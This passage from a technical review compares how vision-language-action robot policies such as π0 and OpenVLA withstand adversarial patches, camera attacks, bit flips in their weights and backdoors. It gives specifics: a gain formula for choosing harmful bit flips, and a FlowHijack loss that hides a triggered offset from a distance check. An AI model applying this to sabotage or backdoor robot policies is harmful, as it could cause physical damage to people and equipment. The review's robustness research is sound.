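| none | token | PaliGemma to OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 48.7% | Pang and colleagues |
| none | denoising | PaliGemma to π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% | Pang and colleagues |

Whether an attack transfers between two models does not depend only on whether their action heads match. A patch computed on π0 before fine-tuning barely affected the fine-tuned model, and Tae and Lee found weak transfer between π0 and π0.5. By contrast, patches computed on OpenVLA, which has a token head, strongly affected OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA. The rows differ in patch placement, number of patched cameras and attack strength, so small gaps between papers mean little.

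### What transfer shows about masking

An attacker can compute a patch without a gradient through the target policy's action head. If such a patch makes a denoising policy fail more often than a random patch does, then adversarial images exist for that policy, even if its own gradient is a poor guide to finding them. The FastWAM patch and EDPA both show that such images exist for π0.

A failed transfer is much weaker evidence, because the target may still be fragile to other patches, as π0.5 was to DRIFT.

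A transferred attack that outperforms the best white-box attack can also reveal masking. On π0, however, none of the transferred patches did as much damage as DRIFT.

### Why patches from OpenVLA do little to π0

Pang and colleagues attribute the failure of their PaliGemma patches on π0.5 to both retrained features and smoothing by the denoising steps, but their results cast doubt on smoothing as a general explanation. A UADA patch computed on OpenVLA from real-robot pictures lowered π0.5's success rate to 82.9%, while the patches from PaliGemma, π0.5's ancestor, had little effect. All of these patches acted through the same denoising head, so the head alone cannot explain why the UADA patch did more damage.

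Liu and colleagues computed a patch on FastWAM and used it against both π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. Relative to a random patch, it cut π0's success rate by about 68% and OpenVLA-OFT's by 44%, so the denoising policy was the easier target. The similarity between FastWAM's head and π0's might have helped, because FastWAM also denoises its actions and the loss acts on the features just before its output. But when the team recomputed UPA-RFAS on FastWAM, π0 again lost more than OpenVLA-OFT did. π0's success rate fell to 49.0%, far below the 86.0% that Lu and colleagues measured with patches from OpenVLA. The two tests differed in more than the source model, because Liu and colleagues also placed a large patch under an object that the robot had to handle.

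The extra camera probably accounts for some of π0's resistance, because a policy can use a clean view to compensate for a patched one. Liu and colleagues' patch was visible to both cameras, which removed that advantage. But DRIFT showed that a clean second view does not reliably protect a policy against an attacker who has its weights.

If Fu and colleagues are right about how their attack works, a patch that imitates a robot arm should affect π0 less than OpenVLA. OpenVLA has to infer the arm's position from the image, whereas π0 also receives joint readings from the robot's sensors. They did not test π0, and none of these studies removed the joint readings to measure their effect. Accurate readings do not protect π0 in general, because DRIFT and the FastWAM patch both made it fail without changing them.

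The difference in encoders has the most direct support. PaliGemma patches fail on OpenVLA even though OpenVLA has a token head, and OpenVLA patches work on a model with a regression head and the same backbone. In these experiments, transfer is more closely associated with a shared pretrained backbone than with the type of head. To measure the head's effect, an attacker could compute patches on PaliGemma and test them on both π0 and π0-FAST, with the same cameras and robot data. If the patches failed on both, the changed features would be the likely cause. If they worked only on π0-FAST, the case for smoothing would be much stronger.

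## Comparisons that change the action head and hold other parts fixed

The claim that denoising heads are more robust comes largely from a test without optimized attacks. Guo and colleagues ran the released versions of OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance. π0's average success rate was 27.9 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but only 5.1 points higher than that of π0-FAST, which shares π0's backbone. Guo and colleagues therefore interpret the 5.1-point lead as an advantage of the denoising head.

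### What the 17 disturbances measure

The table groups Guo and colleagues' detailed results by where each disturbance acts. The numbers are average success rates.

| Where the disturbance acts | Kinds | OpenVLA | π0 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera picture: noise, dead pixels, blur, colour, rotation, shift | 6 | 29.7% | 62.6% | 32.9 |
| Scene: extra objects, lighting | 2 | 68.4% | 93.7% | 25.3 |
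| Instruction: rewording, typing errors, stray phrases | 3 | 55.4% | 80.9% | 25.5 |
| Movement: noise added to the action, pushes on the arm | 6 | 17.2% | 43.2% | 26.0 |

None of these disturbances is a gradient attack. Even the "adversarial prompts" are ordinary instructions with misspellings and irrelevant words. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether π0 would be harder to break with an optimized perturbation.

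The last row also weakens the explanation based on the action head. The six disturbances in that row change the movement after the head has produced it, so the head cannot filter them out. They test whether the policy can recover at later queries. π0's lead was almost as large on these disturbances as on the others, which suggests that it is a better policy in general, not only better at ignoring a corrupted image.

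π0's lead over OpenVLA also comes partly from its higher success rate without disturbances. π0 completed 96.0% of undisturbed episodes in these tests, while OpenVLA's usual average on LIBERO is 76.5%, so π0 was probably about 19.5 points ahead before any disturbance.

The same correction could reverse the order of π0 and π0-FAST, depending on which clean success rate is used for π0-FAST. Under disturbance, π0 kept 65% of its clean success rate. π0-FAST averaged about 57.5% success under disturbance, which is 67% of the clean rate of one published version (85.5%) and 61% of another's (94.2%).

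Guo and colleagues found better evidence in a second test that gradually increased the noise on the picture and on the action. π0 stayed ahead of π0-FAST at nearly every level, and its lead grew with the noise, which a constant difference in clean success would not explain. But π0 also has an action expert that π0-FAST lacks, and the two policies had different robot training.

### What else separates OpenVLA from π0

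The two policies differ in at least seven other ways that could affect an attack.

| Difference | OpenVLA | π0 | Possible effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | SigLIP and DINOv2 | SigLIP | A perturbation exploits weaknesses of particular encoder weights, whatever head follows them. |
| Parameters | 7 billion | about 3.3 billion | Each update takes more computation on the larger network, so an attacker with limited time makes fewer of them. |
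| Cameras on LIBERO | third-person | third-person and wrist | A clean second view can make up for a manipulated one. |
| Joint readings | no | yes | The policy still receives the arm's true position when the picture is misleading. |
| Actions per query | 1 | several, from a chunk of 50 | One bad query spoils several movements, but the attacker can influence fewer queries. |
| Robot training data | third-person pictures | wrist pictures from the start | More varied pictures may make the features less sensitive to a patch. |
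| Clean success on LIBERO | 76.5% | 94.2% | OpenVLA fails more often anyway, and a small error may be enough to spoil an unreliable grasp. |

The direction of some of these effects is uncertain. A second encoder, for instance, might preserve information that the first loses, or might give the attacker more features to corrupt.

A wrist camera alone can make a large difference. *LIBERO-Plus* includes two versions of OpenVLA-OFT with a regression head, one with a wrist camera and one without. When the third-person camera moved, the version with the wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of episodes and the version without it in 16.8%. Under image noise, the figures were 76.7% and 51.4%.

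Training can matter even more. Guo and colleagues retrained OpenVLA on perturbed images, instructions and actions while keeping its token head. The model's success rate under heavy image noise rose from 0.8% to 60.9%, above the ordinary π0's 51.4% under the same noise. Its average success rate over all 17 perturbations rose from 34.4% to 47.6%, which closed almost half of the gap to π0.

The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera is also much more robust than OpenVLA, even though it does not use denoising. Across the seven kinds of disturbance in *LIBERO-Plus*, its success rate averages 59.7%, compared with 16.1% for OpenVLA and 55.9% for π0. The different head, longer chunks and different fine-tuning may each account for some of the improvement over OpenVLA.

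### π0 and π0-FAST under other disturbances

π0's lead over π0-FAST is reversed in *LIBERO-Plus*, which is evidence against the denoising head as the reason for that lead. Under disturbance, π0-FAST averages 63.0% and π0 55.9%, although π0 has the higher clean success rate. π0-FAST also loses fewer points than π0 under six of the seven disturbances, all except a change of background.

Nearly all of π0-FAST's higher average comes from the test that moves the third-person camera, where its success rate is 66.4% and π0's is 15.8%. Over the other six disturbances, the two policies average 62.5% and 62.6%. Their robustness ranking therefore depends on whether the test includes camera movement. Guo and colleagues did not test this directly, and their closest equivalents were rotating and shifting the image.

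Attacks on the cameras give a similar result. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues simulated how lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound affect a camera's picture. Ultrasound, for example, can shake the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, so the camera blurs the picture by correcting for movement that never happened. These attacks need no access to the policy's weights. The table gives success rates at the strongest setting, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

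| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Laser blinding | 0.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% | 61.3% |
| Projected light | 39.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% | 84.2% |
| Coloured strips, electromagnetic | 46.3% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 84.1% |
| Picture cut and misjoined, electromagnetic | 2.2% | 66.4% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Coloured strips, laser | 5.9% | 83.0% | 76.1% | 77.5% |
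| Ultrasound blur | 0.0% | 44.6% | 61.4% | 67.9% |
| Average of the six attacks | 15.6% | 71.8% | 75.2% | 75.2% |

π0 and π0-FAST end with the same average, and π0-FAST loses fewer points because it starts lower. π0-FAST is clearly ahead under laser blinding and ultrasound blur, two of the attacks that destroy the most visual information. Lu, Chen and colleagues credit both policies' resilience to their several cameras.

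On a real Franka arm, however, π0 did better than π0-FAST. Without an attack, both policies completed all ten trials of a block-moving task. Under the six camera attacks, with ten trials each, π0 completed 11 of 60 trials and π0-FAST completed none. Six of π0's 11 successes came under one attack, the electromagnetic coloured strips. The difference between the policies is unlikely to be chance variation between trials, and both had the same clean success rate, so this is some of the best evidence for the denoising head. But it comes from one trained copy of each policy, fine-tuned on an hour of demonstrations for a single task, and another pair might behave differently.

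π0 does not always beat OpenVLA, either. *VLA-RISK* tested both on 64 episodes in which the robot had to select a painting that matched a description. The attack wrote misleading words such as "SELECT LEFT" onto the camera picture. Without the words, π0 succeeded in 37 episodes and OpenVLA in 50.

| Misleading text about | π0, successes left | π0, relative drop | OpenVLA, successes left | OpenVLA, relative drop |
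|---|---|---|---|---|
| an object | 27 | 27% | 40 | 20% |
| an action | 23 | 38% | 40 | 20% |
| a position | 22 | 41% | 42 | 16% |

With misleading object labels, each policy lost ten episodes, and the relative drops differ only because π0 started lower. With the remaining two kinds of text, π0 lost more episodes than the other policy. The backbone does most of the reading of words in a picture, so this test probably measures how the two vision-language models treat written text and reveals little about the action heads.

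### Several heads on one backbone

A cleaner comparison attaches different heads to the same backbone and trains them on the same data. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this with a SigLIP2 image encoder and the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. They trained each policy on the large robot dataset DROID, fine-tuned it on LIBERO and tested it in about 1,000 episodes under the *LIBERO-Plus* disturbances.

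| Head | How it produces a chunk | Success under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | one token after another | 57.7% |
| Regression, small network | one pass | 79.0% |
| Regression, transformer | one pass | 72.7% |
| Regression, transformer | four passes | 74.8% |
| Regression, transformer started from backbone layers | one pass | 79.8% |
| Flow matching, transformer | four steps | 77.4% |
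| Flow matching, transformer started from backbone layers | four steps | 75.2% |

Denoising has no clear advantage over regression here. Flow matching scored 1.6 points below the small regression network, about the gap chance could produce with this many episodes. The comparison between transformer heads depends on their starting weights. With random starting weights and four passes, flow matching beat regression by 2.6 points. When the team copied the last layers of the language model into the head before training, regression beat flow matching by 4.4 points. Copying those layers raised the one-pass regression head's score by 7.1 points, so starting weights mattered more than the choice between regression and denoising.

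The FAST head came last by a wide margin, 19.7 points behind flow matching. The figures include tasks that the policy would have failed even without a disturbance, so the gap may not mean that FAST tokens are fragile. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) compared two heads on undisturbed LIBERO tasks using a related backbone, Qwen2.5-VL. A head that generated tokens one at a time averaged 81.2%, and a diffusion head averaged 94.9%. The token-by-token head used 256 intervals per dimension instead of FAST tokens, so the comparison is not exact, but a similar gap in clean success would explain much of the 19.7 points.

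The same experiment included a third option, discrete diffusion, which starts with blank action tokens and fills them in over several rounds. It averaged 95.1%, so a policy that outputs discrete tokens can match a continuous diffusion head on undisturbed tasks. Discrete diffusion can therefore help separate the effect of discrete actions from the effect of generating them one at a time.

The heads that Sun and colleagues compared also differ in how they read the backbone. FAST tokens come from the language model, the small regression network uses the model's final internal features, and the transformer heads read stored results from its layers. An attacker who corrupts one set of features may do more damage to the head that depends on it. The experiment comes closest to isolating the head's effect under ordinary disturbances, but it did not include gradient attacks.

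### Octo without an attack

People have often used Octo to argue for diffusion heads because diffusion clearly beat regression and discrete tokens when Ghosh and colleagues tried all three on the same network. They think diffusion can represent several valid movements without averaging them and is more precise than discrete actions. They tested each head in 40 trials on one real robot arm, without attacks.

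The ranking of action heads changes with the training. *Effective Tuning Strategies for Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2024) fine-tuned Octo on only 20 demonstrations and found that a single linear layer achieved nearly twice the success rate of the diffusion head. The diffusion head still did poorly with 100 demonstrations. A regression network with more parameters than the diffusion head came close to the linear layer, so the diffusion head's size does not explain its weakness. Octo's original result may therefore reflect how well each head learns from a very large and varied dataset.

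There are few robustness results for Octo either. Ghosh and colleagues observed that the 93-million-parameter version was more robust to changes in the initial scene than the 27-million-parameter version, and less likely to close the gripper too early. Both versions have diffusion heads, so this comparison is evidence about the effect of model size.

There seems to be no published gradient attack on Octo. The nearest evidence is that Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues successfully attacked smaller diffusion policies. In principle, Octo should not be hard to attack, because differentiating through its small diffusion head takes little computation. But the results for smaller policies may not carry over, because Octo's head takes features from a much larger transformer trained on 800,000 robot episodes, and the model also receives the previous image.

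Attacking the three versions from Octo's original comparison would not settle which action head best resists attack. The version with discrete tokens succeeded in only about seven of its 40 trials without an attack, so an attack could turn at most about seven successes into failures.

### One perturbation against five learning algorithms

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, did run gradient attacks on several kinds of policy with the same type of image encoder, a small network called ResNet-18. The policies follow no written instructions and learn one task each. They differ in how they turn features into actions:

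- Vanilla behavior cloning predicts the action directly, like a regression head.
- LSTM-GMM remembers earlier pictures and predicts a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters of actions.
- Implicit behavior cloning gives every possible action a score, called an energy. It samples many candidate actions and searches for the one with the lowest energy.
- Diffusion Policy denoises random numbers into a sequence of actions.
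- VQ-BET predicts discrete codes that stand for whole action chunks, then adds a small continuous correction.

For each camera, the attacker computed one perturbation covering the whole image, limited to a change of 16/256 in each colour value, and added it unchanged to every frame. The attack maximised each policy's training loss, so it used the prediction error for regression, the noise-prediction error for diffusion and mainly the code-prediction loss for VQ-BET. The table gives success rates before and after the attack on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and placing a square nut on a peg.

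| Algorithm | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behavior cloning | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| Implicit behavior cloning | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

Diffusion Policy, which uses denoising, and VQ-BET, which uses discrete codes, did about equally well under attack. On Lift, both kept much more of their success than vanilla behavior cloning did, but on the harder tasks both failed almost every time. The 0.06 difference between them on Lift is too small to be meaningful given the variation across the three seeds (standard deviations of 0.34 for Diffusion Policy and 0.35 for VQ-BET).

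Chance in individual episodes cannot explain so wide a spread, because with 50 episodes per seed it would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07. Some of the perturbations or trained policies must have been much weaker than others. An attacker who computed several perturbations and kept the best might therefore have broken both policies on Lift as well.

Implicit behavior cloning looks robust only on Lift. On the other tasks it almost always failed even without an attack, so an attack could hardly lower its success rate. Kalra and colleagues conjecture that randomness in choosing actions protects this policy and, to a lesser degree, Diffusion Policy. But Diffusion Policy also samples randomly, and its success rate still fell to almost zero on Can and Square. VQ-BET, which doesn't use denoising, did about as well on Lift. Kalra and colleagues also suggest that Diffusion Policy is more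 vulnerable because a fixed perturbation pushes every denoising step in a consistent way, while implicit behavior cloning compares many sampled actions, which gives it some redundancy.

The attack's loss might also be a poor fit for implicit behavior cloning, because it rewards raising the energy of the demonstrated action. Suppose that action is a movement of 0.20, and the attack raises its energy until 0.22 has the lowest energy. The loss has increased, but the robot will probably still lift the cube. An attack that lowered the energy of a distant, harmful action would be a better test.

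### Perturbations that move between the five algorithms

Kalra and colleagues then used each perturbation on the other policies. The table shows the results for the Can task. Each row is the policy the attacker used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the policy that received it. Where the row and column are the same policy, the target is a separately trained copy of that policy. Implicit behavior cloning is missing as a target because its clean success rate is only 0.02.

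| Source of the perturbation | Vanilla behavior cloning | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Vanilla behavior cloning | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Implicit behavior cloning | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| VQ-BET | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

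Perturbations computed on Diffusion Policy were the most effective overall, and they damaged LSTM-GMM more than perturbations computed on another copy of LSTM-GMM. If the diffusion head had hidden the useful gradient, these perturbations should have been weak. However, the attacks used the noise-prediction loss, which passes through only one denoising step at a time, so the result doesn't show that the gradient through a complete denoising chain is equally useful.

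Diffusion Policy was less consistent as a target. On Can, a perturbation from vanilla behavior cloning lowered its success rate to 0.31, so an attacker can find a harmful perturbation without using a denoising head. On Square, perturbations from the other four algorithms left its success rate at 0.87 to 0.93, close to the 0.96 under random noise, while a perturbation from another copy of Diffusion Policy lowered it to 0.12. VQ-BET was less resistant to perturbations from other algorithms on Square, where they lowered its success rate to between 0.22 and 0.47, from 0.68 under random noise.

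The transfer results are less informative about implicit behavior cloning. On Lift, perturbations from the other algorithms left its success rate between 0.77 and 0.79, no lower than under random noise. This is weak evidence of robustness, because transferred perturbations also failed against Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET on Lift, and both were vulnerable there to attacks computed on their own weights.

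Every algorithm in the study used the same image encoder design, but each had its own trained encoder weights. Kalra and colleagues also used released versions of three policies and trained the other two themselves. The results rule out denoising as a strong protection for small policies, at least at this budget. The team varied the budget only on Lift, so the results do not show whether Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET would differ at smaller budgets on Can and Square, where the attack defeated both.

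### A test that would isolate the head

None of these comparisons combines a shared VLA backbone, similar clean success and a strong gradient attack on every head, but researchers already have most of what they would need for one that does. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) attaches FAST, regression and two kinds of flow-matching head to a vision-language backbone. Kim and colleagues' versions of OpenVLA with token, regression and diffusion heads would suit such a comparison even better, because they share a backbone and had fairly similar clean success rates. Attacking those three versions would be a good start.

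A full test would give every policy the same cameras, joint readings, chunk length and robot data, and would train each head in two ways. The first would keep the backbone frozen, so that every head receives identical features from a given image. The second would train the backbone together with the head, as is usual in practice. If the heads differed in robustness only under the second, the likely cause would be the features the backbone learned with each head rather than the computation inside the head.

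A model trained with both FAST tokens and flow matching, such as π\*0.6, allows another comparison. Researchers could run the same trained network twice, with the robot executing the decoded tokens in one run and the flow-matching actions in the other. The backbone weights and training data would be identical, but the separate action expert used for flow matching would remain an extra difference.

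The team could equalise clean success rates by stopping the stronger policies' training early, or by counting only starting positions from which every policy succeeds without an attack. Early stopping might change robustness, so it would be best to report results from both methods.

Each head needs its own attack. A reasonable set would be:

| Head | Losses to try |
|---|---|
| Binned tokens | cross-entropy, and the probability-weighted average of the movement |
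| FAST tokens | cross-entropy towards a complete token sequence that the policy produces for another task |
| Regression | distance from the clean action, and movement in a fixed direction |
| Diffusion or flow matching | noise-prediction or velocity loss at several steps, and movement of the final action in a fixed direction, averaged over noise draws |

For every head, the attacker would also try attacking the shared image encoder, start each search from several random points, and keep the perturbation that does the most damage on separate validation episodes. Each search should run until more updates no longer strengthen the attack. Otherwise, a head might look robust only because its attack takes longer to converge.

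A single budget can hide a difference if it breaks every policy or none. The test should therefore look for the smallest budget that removes half of a policy's clean successes:

$$\epsilon_{50} = \min\{\epsilon : S(\epsilon) \le \tfrac{1}{2}S(0)\}$$

*S*(ε) is the success rate under the strongest attack found at budget ε, and *S*(0) is the success rate without an attack. For a patch attack, the researchers would vary the patch's area instead of ε and report the result separately.

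Comparisons that change only the action head would need nearly 400 episodes per policy at each attack budget to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 50% from one of 60%. They would also need several trained copies of each head. Sun and colleagues found that separately trained copies varied by only 1 to 2 points under ordinary disturbances, but versions of OpenVLA-OFT with the same regression head have differed by almost 40 points under the same transferred patch.

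Transferring attacks between the heads would then help distinguish robustness from gradient masking. Suppose the best attack computed on a flow-matching policy needs a budget of 4/255 to halve its success rate, while the token policy's success rate halves at 2/255. If perturbations computed on the token policy also halve the flow-matching policy's success rate at 2/255, its apparent advantage came from a weak attack. If every kind of attack on the flow-matching policy needs about 4/255, including encoder attacks and gradient-free attacks, the case for real robustness is much stronger.

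## Backdoors and bit flips in the policy's weights

A manipulated image passes through the image encoder and the main network before it affects the action head, so this kind of attack tests all three together. An attacker who changes the policy's stored weights can introduce errors directly in the action head. If repeated denoising corrects errors, a denoising policy should keep working after more of these changes than a policy that computes its action once.

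Besides flipping bits in a finished policy, an attacker can plant a backdoor, usually by retraining the policy to work normally until a chosen object or mark, called the trigger, comes into view.

### Choosing which bits to flip

Gao and colleagues assume that the robot stores each weight as an eight-bit integer from −128 to 127. Some attackers can flip these bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells, a technique called Rowhammer. One flip can change a weight a lot. For example, a weight stored as 5 becomes −123 if its top bit flips.

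To find the most harmful flips, the team calculated how strongly the action responds to each weight *W* and multiplied that by the change Δ*W* the flip would cause:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\partial (a\cdot u)}{\partial W}\,\Delta W$$

Here *a* is the action and *u* is a fixed direction, by default the one that raises every number in the action. The attack flips the bits with the highest gain, at most one per weight.

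| Policy | Head | Suite | No flips | Chosen flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | token | Spatial | 88.0% | 0% after 3 | 80.0% after 300 |
| OpenVLA | token | Object | 80.0% | 0% after 5 | – |
| OpenVLA | token | Goal | 83.3% | 0% after 2 | – |
| OpenVLA | token | Long | 50.0% | 0% after 1 | – |
| π0 | denoising | Spatial | 70.0% | 0% after about 100 | about unchanged after 300 |
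| π0 | denoising | Object | 86.7% | 3.3% after 100 | 70.0% after 100 |
| π0.5 | denoising | Spatial | 93.3% | 0% after 300 | 96.7% after 300 |

OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression head, failed after a single chosen bit flip. It outputs continuous numbers, as π0 does, but was as fragile as the token policy. The divide in these results is therefore between policies that compute each action number once and policies that refine it repeatedly, not between discrete and continuous actions.

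The budgets are approximate. π0.5 still succeeded in 30.0% of episodes after 100 flips, and the next reported budget was 300, so its true limit lies between 100 and 300. Most results come from 30 episodes, and zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6%.

Random flips were mostly harmless because the weights were stored as 8-bit integers, which limits how much a flip can change them. In BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, flipping one particular bit can multiply a small weight by about 10³⁸. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) flipped 68 random bits in a BF16 version of OpenVLA-OFT, and the model's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

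Gao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm running π0.5. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with unmodified weights, in none after changes equivalent to 100 chosen bit flips, and in 16 after 100 random flips. Of the chosen flips, 99 were in the layer that produces the action expert's output. The random flips were spread over the whole network, so this control does not show how much damage random flips in that layer would do.

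These are all software edits that imitate memory faults. The team cites a hardware experiment that produced eight flips in a graphics card's memory, which would be enough to break OpenVLA if the attacker could hit the right bits. They do not claim that anyone could produce the 100 to 300 chosen flips that the denoising policies required.

### How the objective changed the result for π0

The number of bit flips π0 could withstand depended heavily on what the attacker tried to maximise. The table gives π0's success rate on the Spatial suite, which was 70% without flips.

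| Objective | Result on π0 | Result on a one-pass policy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation from the clean action | 76.7% success after 1,000 flips | not run |
| Energy (squared length of the action) | 0% after about 1,000 flips | 0% after 3 flips |
| Movement in a fixed direction | 0% after about 100 flips | 0% after 3 flips |

The first result shows only that the search failed, because the squared-deviation objective has the zero-gradient problem. With the energy objective, π0 needed over 300 times as many bit flips as the one-pass policy. With the better objective, which uses a fixed direction, it still needed about 33 times as many.

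One possible reason for the improvement is that the energy objective can give a low score to flips that push every action in the same direction. Suppose the arm should move by 0.3 in one scene and by −0.3 in another, and a flip raises both numbers slightly. The squared length grows in the first scene and shrinks by almost the same amount in the second, so the flip scores close to zero. Under the fixed-direction objective, both changes add to the flip's score.

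Gao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a fixed direction makes the flips act more consistently across the denoising steps. On their consistency scale, where 1 means that every step pushes the same way, the fixed direction scored 1.000 and the energy objective 0.969. This difference is small compared with the tenfold change in the budget, and they do not claim that it caused the change.

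The result also varied with the direction. In a separate test, π0 succeeded in 18 of 30 episodes without an attack. After 100 flips, it succeeded in 2 episodes with the default direction, in 2, 2 and 4 with three random directions, and in 8 with the opposite of the default.

A better search might need fewer flips to attack π0. The attack chose all its flips from a single gradient calculation, which doesn't account for how one flip changes the effect of the next. This omission matters more for 100 flips than for three. The team tried recalculating the gradient after every flip only on OpenVLA.

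### Whether denoising explains the gap

Denoising corrects some of the errors that altered weights cause. Geens, Haepers and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models*, rounded the weights of three flow-matching policies, including π0.5, to three bits for one denoising step at a time. When they rounded the weights for the first step, the later steps reduced the resulting error to 23% of its original size or less. An error at the last step reached the robot in full, because no later step could correct it.

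A flipped bit, however, stays in place for every denoising step, including the last. *Don't Lose the Future* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on a policy that predicts how the scene will look before it acts. Errors that stayed the same across denoising steps did two to three times as much damage to the prediction as errors of equal size that changed at each step, because the effects of the constant errors added up. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (Coalson, Aahad and colleagues, 2026) found that lasting faults in the weights of video generators did 2.4 to 8.6 times as much harm as one-off calculation errors. The weight faults changed two bits instead of one, so persistence may not account for the whole difference.

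Damping alone seems too weak to explain why π0 needs 33 times as many flips. By the rough estimate in the section on random sampling, denoising would let through about half of a constant disturbance in π0. Because the attacker uses the most damaging flips first, making up for the lost half could take more than twice as many flips, but probably not 33 times as many.

Gao and colleagues' measurements of the action also weaken the explanation. Three bit flips moved OpenVLA's action by 0.105 and π0's by 0.363, which are similar shifts relative to the usual size of each policy's actions (62% and 57%). Yet OpenVLA failed every task after three flips, while π0 still had about half its clean success after 30. π0 may simply recover better from wrong movements.

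OpenVLA also fails after so few flips because of one vulnerable layer near the start of its language model. When the team barred the attacker from changing that layer's weights, 3.1% of the total, and repeated the search on a one-pass policy, the policy still succeeded in 60% of episodes after 100 flips. The unprotected π0 failed completely within the same number of flips. Protecting 14% of π0's action expert did not help in the same way, because the attacker found other weights to target. The difference between three flips and 100 may therefore be due more to how concentrated the sensitive weights are than to any correction during denoising.

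Coarser rounding reverses the ranking of the two models. With every weight stored in four bits and one scale per row, OpenVLA still succeeded in 76.7% of undisturbed episodes, but π0 succeeded in only 10.0%. The team attributes π0's failures to rounding errors that accumulate during denoising, which suggests that denoising doesn't protect against weight errors in general. With finer scales, π0 worked normally and again needed about 100 flips to fail.

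Every one-pass policy in the main comparison belongs to the OpenVLA family, and both denoising policies belong to the π0 family, so other differences between the families could also affect the results. Gao and colleagues state that their experiments do not isolate the effect of the action head. Repeating the attack on π0-FAST, or on OpenVLA with a diffusion head, would help isolate it.

### Faults placed before the action head

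The gap disappears in an experiment that flips bits in layers before the action head. Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 bits in OpenVLA-OFT and in GR00T N1.7, a flow-matching policy. The flips in OpenVLA-OFT were in the layers that pass image features to the language model, and those in GR00T were in the layers that connect the vision-language model to the action head.

The bit flips created a backdoor without retraining. Most of them made one internal value respond strongly to a red mug, and the rest amplified that value until it disrupted the movement.

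| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT with mug, before → after flips | GR00T N1.7 with mug, before → after flips |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.2% → 9.9% | 95.0% → 7.5% |
| Goal | 90.0% → 1.0% | 88.5% → 5.0% |
| Object | 96.6% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| Long | 75.5% → 2.0% | 77.5% → 5.5% |

In the original scenes, neither policy's success rate fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. With added objects in view but no red mug, it fell by at most 6 points. Denoising gave GR00T no visible protection, but both policies came so close to complete failure that the test could have missed a difference at smaller budgets. The weights were in BF16, so the number of flips is not comparable with Gao and colleagues' budgets.

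*DA-PTQ* (2026) gives a reason to expect this result. If the features that guide a diffusion head are distorted, the head uses those same features at every step and has no clean copy to correct them with.

### FlowHijack changes the early velocities

*FlowHijack*, presented at CVPR 2026, describes a backdoor that an attacker adds to π0 by retraining it. An, Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the altered policy and other developers then use it.

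The retraining combines three losses. The ordinary flow-matching loss keeps the policy working on clean pictures. A second loss teaches it to head for a harmful action *B* when the picture contains the trigger, written *x*⁺:

$$L_{BD} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\in[0,\tau_0],\,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(\tau B+(1-\tau)\epsilon,\;x^+,\;\tau)-(B-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

The limit τ₀ restricts this loss to the early part of denoising. The third loss keeps the velocity about as large as it would be without the trigger, so that only its direction changes.

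The harmful action was either a fixed pose or the correct action plus a small constant offset that makes the gripper miss its target. The trigger was a white block of pixels, an object in an unusual state (such as an upside-down cup), or an ordinary object in the background. The table shows how often tasks failed with each trigger present. It compares the offset version with BadVLA, an older backdoor attack designed for OpenVLA, which An and colleagues adapted to π0.

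| Trigger | Attack on π0 | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White block | BadVLA | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White block | FlowHijack | 86.7% | 93.1% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Object state | BadVLA | 62.2% | 11.2% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| Object state | FlowHijack | 64.4% | 100% | 73.1% | 91.1% |
| Background object | BadVLA | 67.1% | 11.7% | 71.1% | 15.3% |
| Background object | FlowHijack | 88.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

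With these two natural triggers, the offset version lowered π0's clean success rate by at most 3.4 points. It was also harder to filter out than the fixed-pose version. A check that rejected movements ending more than ten centimetres from the goal cut the fixed-pose version's failure rate from 100% to 17.8%, but reduced the offset version's only to 82.2%. The loss on the velocity's size made the movements look more normal. Without it, the gripper's recorded speed in one task rose above 20 metres per second, compared with a normal peak of six to seven. Both speeds are too high for a real arm of this type, so only the comparison is informative.

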